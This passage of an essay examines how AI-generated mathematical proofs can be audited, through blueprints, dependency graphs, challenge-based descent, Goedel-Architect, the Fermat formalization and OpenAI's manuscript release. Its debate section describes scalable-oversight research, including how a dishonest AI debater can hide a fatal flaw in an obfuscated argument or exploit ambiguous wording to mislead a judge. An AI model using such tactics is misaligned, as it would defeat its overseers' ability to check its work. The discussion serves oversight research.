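   5.3  A product of primes with remainder 3 also has remainder 3.
   5.4  QED
        Reason: by 5.1 and 5.2, if no prime factor had
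        remainder 1, all would have remainder 3. By 5.3,
        n would then have remainder 3.
```

The opponent names 5.3, and the author expands it:

```
   5.3.1  If a and b have remainder 3, so does ab.
          Reason: multiply out (4j + 3)(4k + 3).
   5.3.2  QED
          Reason: apply 5.3.1 once for each further prime.
```

The opponent names step 5.3.1. The judge multiplies out and gets 4(4jk + 3j + 3k + 2) + 1, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the leaf is wrong. The judge doesn't need to know what the theorem is or read any other line of the proof.

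By the composition principle, an expansion of a false step must contain a false step or an invalid QED, so there is always an error for the opponent to name. The opponent should name the first false step at each level, because a later false step may follow correctly from it, and the judge would then find nothing wrong with the leaf.

If every step has ten steps below it, a proof with a million (10⁶) leaves has six levels. The opponent therefore makes six choices, and the author shows only 60 steps. With a billion leaves, the opponent would make nine choices.

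If the author has already published every level, the opponent can name the faulty leaf without the descent. The descent is useful when the lower levels don't exist yet, because the author then writes only the parts that someone challenges. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's short argument may become too long even for the system to write out once it includes every detail a person needs to judge it.

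An author who writes the lower levels of a proof only when a step is challenged can replace a bad argument with a good one. The procedure then tests whether the challenged step is true, but it may miss a flaw in the author's original reason for it. To test the original proof, the auditor must have the author commit to all its levels before the first challenge.

### From delegated computation to debate

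Computer scientists use a similar search to check work done by someone else's machine. In refereed delegation of computation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed around 2011, a client asks two servers to run the same long program. If their answers differ, the client compares their records of the program's state at the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement, then repeats this within that half until one step is left. For a program of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The client then runs the disputed step itself to learn which server was wrong. At least one server has to be honest, because if both give the same wrong answer, the client has no disagreement to trace.

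Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question before a human judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that their analysis assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version, the side with the correct answer needs little more computing than solving the problem alone would take. The judge asks for a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation. For example, a person might judge a long contract by reading only a few of its sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved such results for several settings, including one in which human judgments vary at random, and formalized the main theorem for that setting in Lean.

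For this to work on a written proof, the judge must be able to check every leaf from what the leaf lists, or the decision may depend on which side sounds more convincing. The author also must not reword a step after it is challenged. In debates between people, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning after hearing the reply. They addressed this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent ask a debater what an earlier claim meant.

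The opponent must also be able and willing to find the fault. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems grade university-level proofs, reports that the usual AI judges correlate poorly with experts. An opponent built from the same model as the author may miss the same faults. A human opponent may have no reason to spend weeks searching unless someone pays for each fault found. If no challenge arrives, an auditor can't tell whether the proof is sound or the opponent didn't look hard enough, though planting known faults helps here too.

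### When neither side can find the flaw

Even a capable opponent can fail to find an error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges. Changing the rules fixed several problems, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no fix for it. They thought it might also limit iterated amplification, a training method that Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). In that method, a model learns to imitate a tree of copies of a person, each working on a small part of a task.

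*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both sides know from fast tests that x is not prime, but the proof's author claims that it is and divides the claim into ten steps. The first step says that x has no divisor in the first tenth of the range from 2 to √x, the second says the same about the next tenth, and so on.

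Exactly one of the ten steps is false, the one whose range contains the smaller prime factor. The opponent would have to know roughly where that factor is to name the false step, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number. The author may not know which step is false either. The opponent can only guess, with a one in ten chance of being right, and would have to guess correctly in each of about 300 rounds to reach a leaf such as "this number does not divide x".

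This opponent could also win by proving directly that x is not prime. If x were prime, raising a smaller positive number to the power x − 1 and dividing by x would leave remainder 1. Because x is not prime, almost any choice of the smaller number will leave a different remainder. The calculation takes about 2,000 squarings. Both sides can work out every intermediate value, so if the author disputes the result, the two sides can search for the first squaring on which they disagree. This search fails for the ten ranges because neither side knows the right answer at each step.

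An opponent often has no short proof that a conclusion is wrong, even when it is confident of that. If the judge rules for the author whenever the opponent can't name a false step, a dishonest author can win with an obfuscated argument. But if the opponent can win by saying there must be an error somewhere, it can defeat every long correct proof.

A mathematician can create the same situation by accident. An honest author who has made a subtle mistake doesn't know where it is, and an opponent of similar ability may not find it or even suspect that something is wrong. The mistake that so many reviews missed in the Manin constant paper was of this kind.

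### Estimates in place of accusations

In prover–estimator debate, the author still divides the claim into parts, but the opponent estimates the probability that each part is true. The author then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. Both sides receive rewards in every round.

In the example, the opponent can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no divisor. It then expects one of the ten steps to be false, which is enough to reject the author's conclusion without identifying the false one. To win, the author has to find a range whose estimate is noticeably wrong, which is impossible for an author who can't tell the false step from the true ones. If the author obfuscates again in the next round, the opponent's probabilities will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, or 1% here. An author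 who can find the false step may win a round, but an opponent with similar resources should then be able to find it too.

The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the conclusion stays the same if the estimates for its parts change slightly. A scientific case built on many separate pieces of evidence may satisfy this, but a long proof does so less easily because it needs every step. If an opponent independently gave each of a million steps a 99.9999% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 37%. The estimates would need to be even more accurate before the author could win with a correct proof. Prover–estimator debate therefore answers the objection for some kinds of argument, but an auditor can't assume that it does so for a particular mathematical proof.

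*How to Avoid Debate* removes the need for an opponent who is willing and able to search for faults. It extends interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a single prover it doesn't trust, to computations that call on an outside source of judgments, such as a person. But as with the encodings for random checks, the computation has to be in a form that the verifier's questions can test.

### Three ways to check the same faulty proof

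Suppose a proof has a million leaves, exactly one of which is faulty, and a judge recognizes the fault when shown it. If the judge checks 40 leaves at random, the chance of catching the fault is 40 in a million, or 0.004%.

An expert can do better by narrowing the search. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fault is among the 1,000 leaves the expert doubts most. Checking 40 of those at random gives a 2% chance of catching it, 500 times the chance from a random sample of the whole proof. If fluent prose hides all the useful cues, the fault is no more likely to be among those 1,000 leaves than among any other 1,000, and the expert's chance falls back to 0.004%.

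If an opponent has found the fault, the judge needs to check only one leaf. But finding it may take the opponent a lot of work. At GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 5.65% in Hard2Verify, an opponent that read every leaf would wrongly flag about 56,500 of them. If it could make only one challenge and picked a flag at random, it would do worse than the random sample. It therefore has to check its objections carefully before it challenges a leaf, and the auditor should penalize failed challenges so that the opponent doesn't leave this work to the judge.

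| Who chooses | What the judge checks | Chance of catching the fault | What this method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 40 leaves | 0.004% | Any rare fault |
| Expert | 40 leaves | 2% under the assumption above | Faults in passages that look routine |
| Opponent | One leaf per challenge | The opponent's chance of finding the fault and recognizing it as real | Faults that the opponent can't locate or chooses not to report |

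In a formal proof, a kernel has already checked the leaves, so an opponent is more useful for finding bad definitions. The opponent names one definition in the final theorem's reading set and an object that the definition misclassifies. Guu's definition of "IsPrime" leaves out 2 and 3, so the opponent would only have to name the number 2.

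## Having AI systems write the blueprint and fill it in

An AI system can now both write a blueprint and fill it in, work that mathematicians and Lean programmers used to divide between them. It splits a theorem into nodes, states each one in Lean and tries to prove them separately. If it can't prove a node, it revises the graph and tries again.

In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in detail and publish its prompts. The system runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model anyone can download.

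### One pass through the loop

Goedel-Architect starts from a formal theorem stated by someone else. A model writes a Lean file of definitions and lemmas that lead up to the theorem, using LeanArchitect's annotations. At this stage, it puts `sorry_using` in place of every proof, followed by a list of the nodes that the proof may use.

The prompt requires every lemma to follow almost trivially from the nodes it lists, with at most one or two new ideas. Each lemma also needs a self-contained English statement that includes all its hypotheses, and a proof sketch that cites every listed node by name. The prompt forbids phrases such as "obviously" and "one can check". Lamport asks much the same of human authors.

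Suppose the model drafts these two nodes for the toy theorem, along with three other lemmas:

```lean
@[blueprint
  (statement := /-- For every natural number n, 8 divides n^2 - 1. -/)
  (proof := /-- n^2 - 1 = (n - 1)(n + 1), and both factors are even. -/)]
lemma eight_dvd (n : ℕ) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry_using []

@[blueprint
  (statement := /-- For every prime p > 3, 24 divides p^2 - 1. -/)
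  (proof := /-- `eight_dvd` gives the factor 8. `not_three` and
    `three_dvd` give the factor 3, and `combine` gives 24. -/)]
theorem twentyfour_dvd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) :
    24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry_using [eight_dvd, not_three, three_dvd, combine]
```

Software checks the file before any proving starts. It rejects a file that changes the theorem's statement, adds an axiom or uses the tactic that trusts compiled code. Once the file compiles, the software checks the graph. Every listed name must belong to a node, and the links must not form a cycle. The graph must have exactly one main theorem, which must depend on every other node, directly or indirectly. If a check fails, the model corrects the file and submits it again.

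This draft would pass, although `eight_dvd` is false. The checks test only the plan's structure. They require every node to have an English statement, but they don't compare that statement with the Lean code. A useless lemma also passes if some other node lists it, because the model has only declared the links at this stage.

The system then sends each node to its own prover, and the provers work in parallel. A prover sees only its node and the nodes on its list, but it can run Lean and search Mathlib. When a prover submits a proof, the system pastes it under the original statement, so the prover can't succeed by changing the claim.

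In the example, the theorem's prover succeeds at once because it takes `eight_dvd` as given. The prover for `eight_dvd` tries n = 2, finds that 8 does not divide 3, and proves the lemma's negation. A revision model then adds the hypothesis that n is odd, writes a new lemma `prime_odd`, and puts it on the theorem's list. The theorem's old proof no longer works, so a prover must redo it. The other three lemmas keep their proofs because their statements have not changed.

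### When a node fails

False lemmas are common in these drafts. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, stated in Lean. For 292 of them (43%), a prover formally disproved at least one lemma in the system's plan. The true figure may be higher, because provers also flagged some lemmas as possibly false but could not disprove them.

One plan included the false claim that every non-decreasing function f from the natural numbers to the integers with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) has the form f(n) = n^k. The zero function is a counterexample, since n^k is 1 at n = 1. The revision added the hypothesis f(1) = 1. Another plan included an incorrect lemma that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists the least significant digit first, so the zero goes at the beginning. The revision corrected this lemma and a similar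 one about multiplying by four, and removed the nodes that depended on the mistake.

More often, a prover runs out of budget without proving or disproving the lemma. It must then report whether the lemma seems false or just too hard, describe where it got stuck and propose a fix. For a hard lemma, the fix is a list of smaller lemmas.

In one problem, the difficult lemma was that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five different integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover got stuck on low-level rewriting, but its report contained the right argument. With at most two nonzero coefficients, the polynomial is either x⁵ or x⁵ + axᵏ. If it is x⁵, or if k is at least 2, then 0 is a repeated root. If k = 0, there is at most one integer root, and if k = 1, there are at most three. The revision made each case a lemma, and the provers proved them all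 on the next pass.

People who write a blueprint get this kind of feedback when a colleague tells them that a lemma is wrong or too big. Goedel-Architect gives it within one pass, with a counterexample that Lean has checked or a plan for splitting the node.

### What the graph adds

Goedel-Architect solved 242 of the 244 high-school problems in the MiniF2F test set and 508 of the 672 in PutnamBench. It drafted one blueprint per problem, then revised it up to eight times for MiniF2F and sixteen for PutnamBench. The whole PutnamBench run cost $294. With AI-written proofs in ordinary language to guide the first draft, and up to four attempts, it solved 597 of the PutnamBench problems.

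Chung and colleagues ran other methods on the same model, because these scores alone don't show that the graph helped. Hilbert, an earlier system, also splits goals into smaller ones, but it works down from each goal separately and has no shared graph.

| Method | MiniF2F | PutnamBench (random 200 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes a whole proof without tools, 32 tries | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| Single agent with Lean and library search, 32 tries | 97.1% | 54.5% |
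| Hilbert, one run | 83.6% | not reported |
| Hilbert with Goedel-Architect's node prover, one run | 84.4% | not reported |
| Goedel-Architect, one run | 99.2% | 76.0% |

On the easier problems, a single agent that works on the theorem in one piece does almost as well. The graph helps more on the harder set, where the single agent needed several times as many tokens (units of text) to reach a comparable score. Splitting the theorem does not fully explain this advantage, because Hilbert also splits theorems and scored lower than the single agent on MiniF2F, although Hilbert had only one run.

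Revision seems to account for most of the gain. Goedel-Architect solved 200 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (29.8%) with its first blueprints and another 308 over sixteen rounds of revision. An AI system's first plan is therefore a poor guide to how the finished proof will go. The comparison can't separate the effects of the shared graph and the failure reports, since Goedel-Architect has both and the single agent has neither.

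Choosing the nodes is sometimes the hardest part. The system failed on nine competition problems in 4 to 12 runs each, then solved all nine when it was given a proof in ordinary language to follow in its first draft. Chung and colleagues conclude that it could not work out the graph from the formal statement alone. But the guiding proofs came from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have supplied mathematical ideas that DeepSeek's model lacked, as well as a structure. The comparison also covers only problems on which unguided runs had already failed, which exaggerates the contrast.

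New problems are a stricter test, because solutions to old competition problems may be in a model's training data. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model involved, Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems, each with a Gemini proof as a guide.

### Two projects with human reviewers

The benchmarks supply a theorem already stated in Lean. In a research project, the AI system may write that statement too, and nobody has an official version to compare it with.

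Zhu and colleagues tried a mixed approach on Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. The theorem approximates a function near a point by a polynomial and gives the error as an integral. GPT-5 Pro wrote a proof and turned it into a blueprint file, and Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, tried to fill in the missing proofs. After GPT-5 Pro revised the blueprint's graph, Aristotle proved all but three nodes.

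Those three lemmas were false for the same reason. They concerned a function on an interval but used Lean's ordinary derivative, which at an endpoint also depends on values outside the interval. Lean has a separate derivative that uses only values inside it. Zhu and colleagues corrected the statements, which made the lemmas true, and finished the proofs by hand. They also found that just asking GPT-5 Pro to "refine" the graph did not reliably fix the causes of failure, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of unsolved nodes. They suggested that counterexamples and proposals for missing lemmas would be better feedback, and Goedel-Architect's provers now supply both.

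In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) gave AI agents a much larger task. A matrix product state describes the quantum state of a chain of particles by a short list of matrices. Different lists can describe the same states. The fundamental theorem of the subject is that two lists in a standard form describe the same states only when a single change of basis turns one into the other.

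The agents wrote all of the Lean code and the blueprint. One agent assigned the work, and others searched Mathlib, wrote proofs, simplified them or updated the blueprint to match the code. An automated reviewer compared the formal statements with the blueprint and the published papers, and looked for hypotheses stronger than those in the papers. The core of the result has about 62,000 lines and 2,300 declarations, and its blueprint has 12 chapters and 150 pages. The model fees for the full 227,000-line library were $20,206.

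The human supervisor reviewed the blueprint in six rounds, with help from separate review agents, but wrote no Lean. Each round found between 10 and 30 problems. The problem that caused the most extra work was an unneeded assumption. Physicists can normalize the matrices in either of two ways, but usually not in both at once. The agents assumed both, which made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of states. They had built many later lemmas on that assumption before anyone noticed.

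The agents also replaced the intended comparison, which is between states of every finite length, with one about the limit as the length goes to infinity. The coefficients can oscillate instead of converging, so the limit does not contain the information the theorem needs. The agents could not fix this by changing the proof, and they found the right approach only after the reviewers told them that the definition was wrong. In other places the Lean was correct, but the blueprint's text no longer matched it.

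In the Taylor project, the bad statements were false, so their proofs failed and the graph showed where to look. The extra assumption in the tensor network project made its theorem easier to prove, so Lean reported no error. A loop that responds only to failed nodes will therefore correct false statements but miss true ones that are weaker than intended. Catching those requires a reader who knows what the theorem should state. Lu and colleagues had Cirac, who co-wrote the main papers on the theorem, but many projects will not have a reader with that expertise.

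The blueprint made that review practical, since reading 150 pages takes much less time than reading 62,000 lines of Lean. The supervisor's work grows with the number of definitions and statements but, as Lu and colleagues note, not with the length of individual proofs.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with a shared graph

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used the same loop on a far larger scale. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. Claude's agents wrote all the other statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them.

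The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate. The agents succeeded after they moved to a platform called Prove2Me. It is built around what DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, calls a "unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs". The agents used this shared tree to decide what to prove next, and searched its plain-language descriptions for results they could reuse.

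Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. They also caught bad estimates. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which the project expected to take months. The graph also changed during the run. On the seventh day, the count of proved theorems fell because the agents had rearranged the links, leaving some proved theorems outside the main proof.

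The finished graph has 29,511 theorems, and their proof files contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, an average of 18 per theorem. Proving one theorem of that size is a sensible task for one prover, but the graph has far too many nodes for a person to read. Readers need a smaller graph that summarizes this one, as the top level of a Lamport proof summarizes the steps below it.

The human-led blueprint for the same theorem can't serve as that upper level, because after the opening reduction it describes a different argument from Anthropic's. Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial College London is formalizing a modern proof, and the blueprint for its first phase is 86 pages long. According to Buzzard's *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, that phase aims to derive the theorem from a precise list of results known in the 1980s. Anthropic's proof adapts 106 files from the Imperial project and an earlier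 one, then takes the older route through the 1995 exposition and proves everything it needs.

Anthropic released the code with a written walk-through and a chart of the main milestones. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself. A reader in a discussion opened by jlebar (2026) quotes Buzzard's blog, where he writes that the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem. He adds that he still owes his funders a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to write one.

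Here are the sizes of three AI formalizations from 2026 and the text available to a reader of each.

| Project | Date | Lean code | Readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product states | July | About 62,000 lines in the core | A 150-page blueprint linked to the code, review reports and notes on rejected approaches |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August | About 13 million lines | A walk-through, a chart of milestones and the 1995 exposition |
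| Stacks Project, by Axiom Math | November | About 16 million lines | The original reference work of 7,654 pages |

The Stacks Project is a good candidate for a blueprint because it was already divided into short numbered results, each with a permanent tag. Linking each tag to a Lean declaration would let a geometer check one result at a time. At about 2,100 lines of code per page, the right declaration would be hard to find without these links.

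People also worked with AI to formalize the sphere-packing proofs in 8 and 24 dimensions. Maryna Viazovska and others finished in February 2026, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. Viazovska was formalizing her own work, so the project had an expert who could say what each statement should mean.

### Recovering a blueprint from finished code

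If a proof comes only as code, someone has to build the blueprint afterwards. Software can extract every declaration and link from the code, so the difficult part is choosing which declarations to show.

A declaration makes a good node if it is a bottleneck, meaning that the theorem uses a large group of lemmas only through it. If the code for the toy theorem contained fifty small lemmas about odd numbers, and the theorem used them only through D, a reader could take D as given and ignore all fifty. A program can look for bottlenecks by testing whether every chain of links from the theorem to some large group of lemmas passes through a single declaration. But a bottleneck may have a technical statement that no textbook contains. A person or an AI system then has to restate it in ordinary language, and the restatement can be wrong.

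The summary may describe a famous argument when the code uses a different one. On the sixth day of the Fermat run, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to reread the statements in a finished part of the proof, which shows that certain representations attached to elliptic curves are irreducible. Mathematicians often cite a 1978 paper by Barry Mazur for this, but Claude concluded that its agents had followed the argument of Mazur's 1977 paper on torsion points. Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in these excerpts. If Claude was right, a summary written from memory of the literature would have named the wrong argument, even though every theorem it mentioned was true.

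A summary can also overstate what was proved. Here, a node labelled "Ribet's theorem" would be too broad, because Anthropic says its code proves the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases the argument needs.

Linking every node of the summary to a formal lemma makes these mistakes easier to find. For each node, a program can confirm that the named lemma exists and that the final theorem depends on it. It can also compare the dependencies in the summary with those in the code. For example, if the Lean proof of the toy theorem used the argument from remainders, no lemma that the theorem uses would match D in a summary based on factors of 8 and 3.

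The summary can leave out a step even if its links are correct. To test for this, an auditor can copy the linked statements into a new file, replace their proofs with `sorry`, and ask a prover to derive the theorem from them and Mathlib alone. If the prover succeeds quickly, the listed nodes are enough. If it fails, the summary may be missing a lemma, or the remaining step may just be long. Success doesn't show that the original code combines the nodes in the same way, so the auditor also needs to compare the links.

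A person still has to compare each English statement with its lemma and the definitions behind it.

An auditor could run the same tests on the written accounts of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, especially Rubinstein's guide, which has thirteen numbered hypotheses. The auditor could look for a lemma in the code that matches each hypothesis, then check that the code's proof of the guide's main inequality uses all thirteen. If it uses twelve of them and a different lemma in place of the remaining one, the guide describes a different proof at that point and should be corrected.

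## What to require of AI-generated mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not yet released. It grouped them into 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean proof. OpenAI had set a higher standard two months earlier in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where the model formalized every argument.

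The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes: repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

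### Tracing the sign error

With a declared dependency graph covering all 722 manuscripts, a program could have found the affected papers immediately. It would mark the node with the sign error, then every node that lists a marked node as a dependency, and repeat until it found no new nodes to mark. In the toy proof, it would mark only G for a fault in D, but B, C and G for a wrong definition in A. If each manuscript had 50 nodes, searching the roughly 36,000 nodes would take a computer well under a second.

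The families show which manuscripts are related but not which results each one uses, so they can't replace this search. Searching by node is also more precise than searching by manuscript, because a withdrawn paper may contain a lemma that doesn't depend on the sign error and that its author could keep.

A result with two proofs needs a separate list of dependencies for each, because it loses its support only if both proofs contain a marked node. For example, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one of the October manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, so after the November checks of Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis, the statement would stand even if OpenAI's argument failed.

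The graph would not have caught the sign error, so someone had to check that node or formalize it. The search also misses any paper that uses the broken construction without listing it. And because one model wrote all the manuscripts, it could have made the same mistake in a paper with no link to the first. After finding a fault, an auditor should search for similar arguments as well as for dependents.

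### Statements, nodes and their size

Several groups have proposed or adopted rules for AI-generated mathematics. They include the working group behind the *Leiden Declaration*; the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians; and Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified results that Kim Morrison launched in August 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About*. Their rules cover only some of the seven requirements below.

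The author should first fix the final statement and all the definitions it needs. If the wording can change during review, an author can answer an objection by quietly weakening the theorem, and earlier readers will have checked a different claim. In a Lean project, the challenge file fixes the statement. Palomar limits this file to 1,000 lines and 100 KiB, and requires a written explanation of each definition the statement needs. The file may import only Lean's core, Mathlib and two other named libraries. Fixing the statement and definitions takes very little work if those libraries already contain the right concepts, but it can be most of the work in a field without library definitions.

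Every definition, lemma and theorem needs a name and a complete list of dependencies. Without these lists, nobody can trace an error or say what an incomplete check has established. In a large release, the names must also be unambiguous across manuscripts, for example "manuscript 214, Lemma 3.2, version 2". A system that drafts its own blueprint already has the dependency lists, so its operator only has to publish them. Software can extract them from code, but for prose the author has to type them, and someone should test them by checking each node using only its listed premises. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI wants its future publications to describe dependencies better.

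A size limit stops an author from hiding the hard part in one enormous node. Palomar caps each Lean file at 10,000 lines, which keeps files manageable but does little to limit the size of a node. Alpöge's original proof averaged about 100 lines per file and was still unreadable. A useful limit would apply to what a checker has to read, such as one page of proof and ten listed statements, with an exception for calculations that a program can repeat. The author then has to write more intermediate statements, each with all its hypotheses. This takes work, but it also exposes mistakes, like the false lemmas in Goedel-Architect's plans.

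### References and status

For each result from outside the proof, the author should state exactly what the proof uses and where to find it, down to the theorem number and the edition. A vague citation can hide a missing hypothesis, and it makes the affected papers hard to find when someone corrects the source. The *Leiden Declaration* asks authors for "precise and complete references to previous results". Opening each source and comparing its hypotheses with the ones in use takes time, but an AI system can't skip this, since it may have invented the reference.

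These references serve a different purpose from citations that give credit. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. A proof can take its main idea from a paper without using any theorem from it. If both kinds of citation go into one bibliography, a reader can't tell which ones the proof logically depends on.

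Each node also needs a status, so that readers don't mistake a partly checked proof for a finished one. It is better to record machine checks and human checks separately than to give each node a single label, because the kernel may have accepted a node's proof while nobody has compared its formal statement with the text. Each record should include the name of the person or program, the date and the version. A program can then work out the status of the theorem and list the unchecked nodes it depends on.

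The 42% figure for OpenAI's release is too coarse for this. It counts main results, so a manuscript with one unformalized lemma looks the same as one with no formal proof. AGMAI asks for a more informative label, such as "formalized except for standard results that the community accepts." Recording a machine check takes almost no work once the formal proof exists. A human reading takes a lot of work, and the author's main obligation is to say when nobody has done one. Palomar discourages careless answers by shipping its template with an invalid review status, which the author has to replace before submitting.

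### Corrections that follow the graph

When an author changes a node, some earlier checks stop being valid. The graph shows which.

| What the author does | What needs a new local check |
|---|---|
| Repairs a proof without changing the statement or its wording | That node only |
| Changes a node's statement | That node and every node that lists it |
| Changes a definition | Every node that uses the definition, and every node that lists one of those |
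| Adds a missing dependency | That node, plus a new search for cycles |
| Withdraws a proof without replacing it | No other node, but everything that depends on this one becomes conditional |

In the second row, the rechecking often stops after one level. If G as stated still follows from the corrected D, nothing that uses G needs rechecking. If G's statement has to change too, the rechecking continues with the nodes that list G.

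OpenAI records its corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public, according to The Free Press Journal. Readers can then see what changed, but anyone whose paper relies on a corrected lemma also needs to be notified, which a version history alone doesn't do. A repository that tracks dependencies could send that warning automatically. The author making the correction would have little extra work, just a note listing which nodes changed and whether their statements did.

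### Code that others can rebuild

The last requirement is that the author of a formal proof publish the complete code and fix the versions of Lean and every library, so that anyone can repeat the machine checks. Otherwise readers have only the author's report that the code compiled. Palomar identifies each submission by a commit hash, a 40-character code for one exact state of the files. It then builds the project in a sandbox and runs Comparator with two independent kernels.

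Small projects need a modest amount of storage. The libraries downloaded for Palomar's template, which contains only a toy theorem, took up about 7.7 GiB. Moving a finished project to the registry can take extra time because the author may have to split large files and adapt the code to a recent version of Lean.

### What validity needs and what understanding needs

To be valid, a Lean proof needs to meet only the first and last of the seven requirements, a fixed statement and code that others can rebuild. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* repeats four questions that Buzzard posted on his blog on 12 November for any result "verified in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? An auditor can answer all four without knowing how the argument goes.

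Checking that a prose proof is valid also depends on the other requirements, except the one about code. People can check the proof only by reading it, so they need to know what each step uses, how much they have to read and which steps nobody has checked yet. A missing dependency graph is therefore a serious defect in an unformalized manuscript, though only an inconvenience in Alpöge's proof.

Meeting the requirements on the list doesn't by itself make either kind of proof understandable. Readers can navigate a graph with short nodes, but they can't tell from it which lemma contains the new idea, or why anyone would try it. Tao praises blueprints because contributors can prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof. This is excellent for sharing work, but it also means a project can finish with very few people who understand the whole argument.

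Readers need explanation as well as structure to understand a proof. AGMAI recommends that the AI company have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and without wordy reasoning or invented terminology. The *Leiden Declaration* suggests that mathematical organizations could require human descriptions of the central arguments. A program can test most of the seven requirements, but a mathematician has to judge whether an introduction explains the proof.

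### What the existing rules ask for

| Requirement | *Leiden Declaration* | AGMAI's norms for release | Palomar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed final statement | Not mentioned | Precise statements, and a challenge file for formal proofs | Required, with a length limit |
| Named nodes and dependencies | Not mentioned | Suggests machine-readable links between prose and code | Not required |
| Size limit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Applies to files, not nodes |
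| Exact references | Precise and complete | Sources of related ideas | Sources, each with its relationship to the code |
| Status | Disclosure of the tools used | Formalization status of each paper | Proof counts and review status of each project |
| Versioned corrections | Not mentioned | Permanent identifiers and a record of changes | An exact commit for each version |
| Code others can rebuild | Open-science principles, and formal proofs where feasible | Community standards for Lean code | Required, and rebuilt by the registry |

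The biggest gap is in the second row. None of the three requires a dependency graph, although AGMAI's suggestion would come close if its links covered individual lemmas.

The three documents have different purposes. The Declaration sets out values and general duties, so its lack of technical detail is not surprising. Palomar aims to settle a narrow question. In What's new's *Palomar*, which announces the registry, Tao explains that people who aren't experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a repository proves what it claims. According to Palomar's documentation, its check does not establish that a result is significant, new or faithful to its source.

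AGMAI's norms are the most detailed, and they apply only to results that nobody yet understands. The panel wants a paper that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for to go through the usual process of preprint, peer review and talks. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and that they chose to form an independent group instead. The members take no payment. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), by one of the nine members, adds that they have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public. The panel received more than 600 replies from mathematicians before it published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release.

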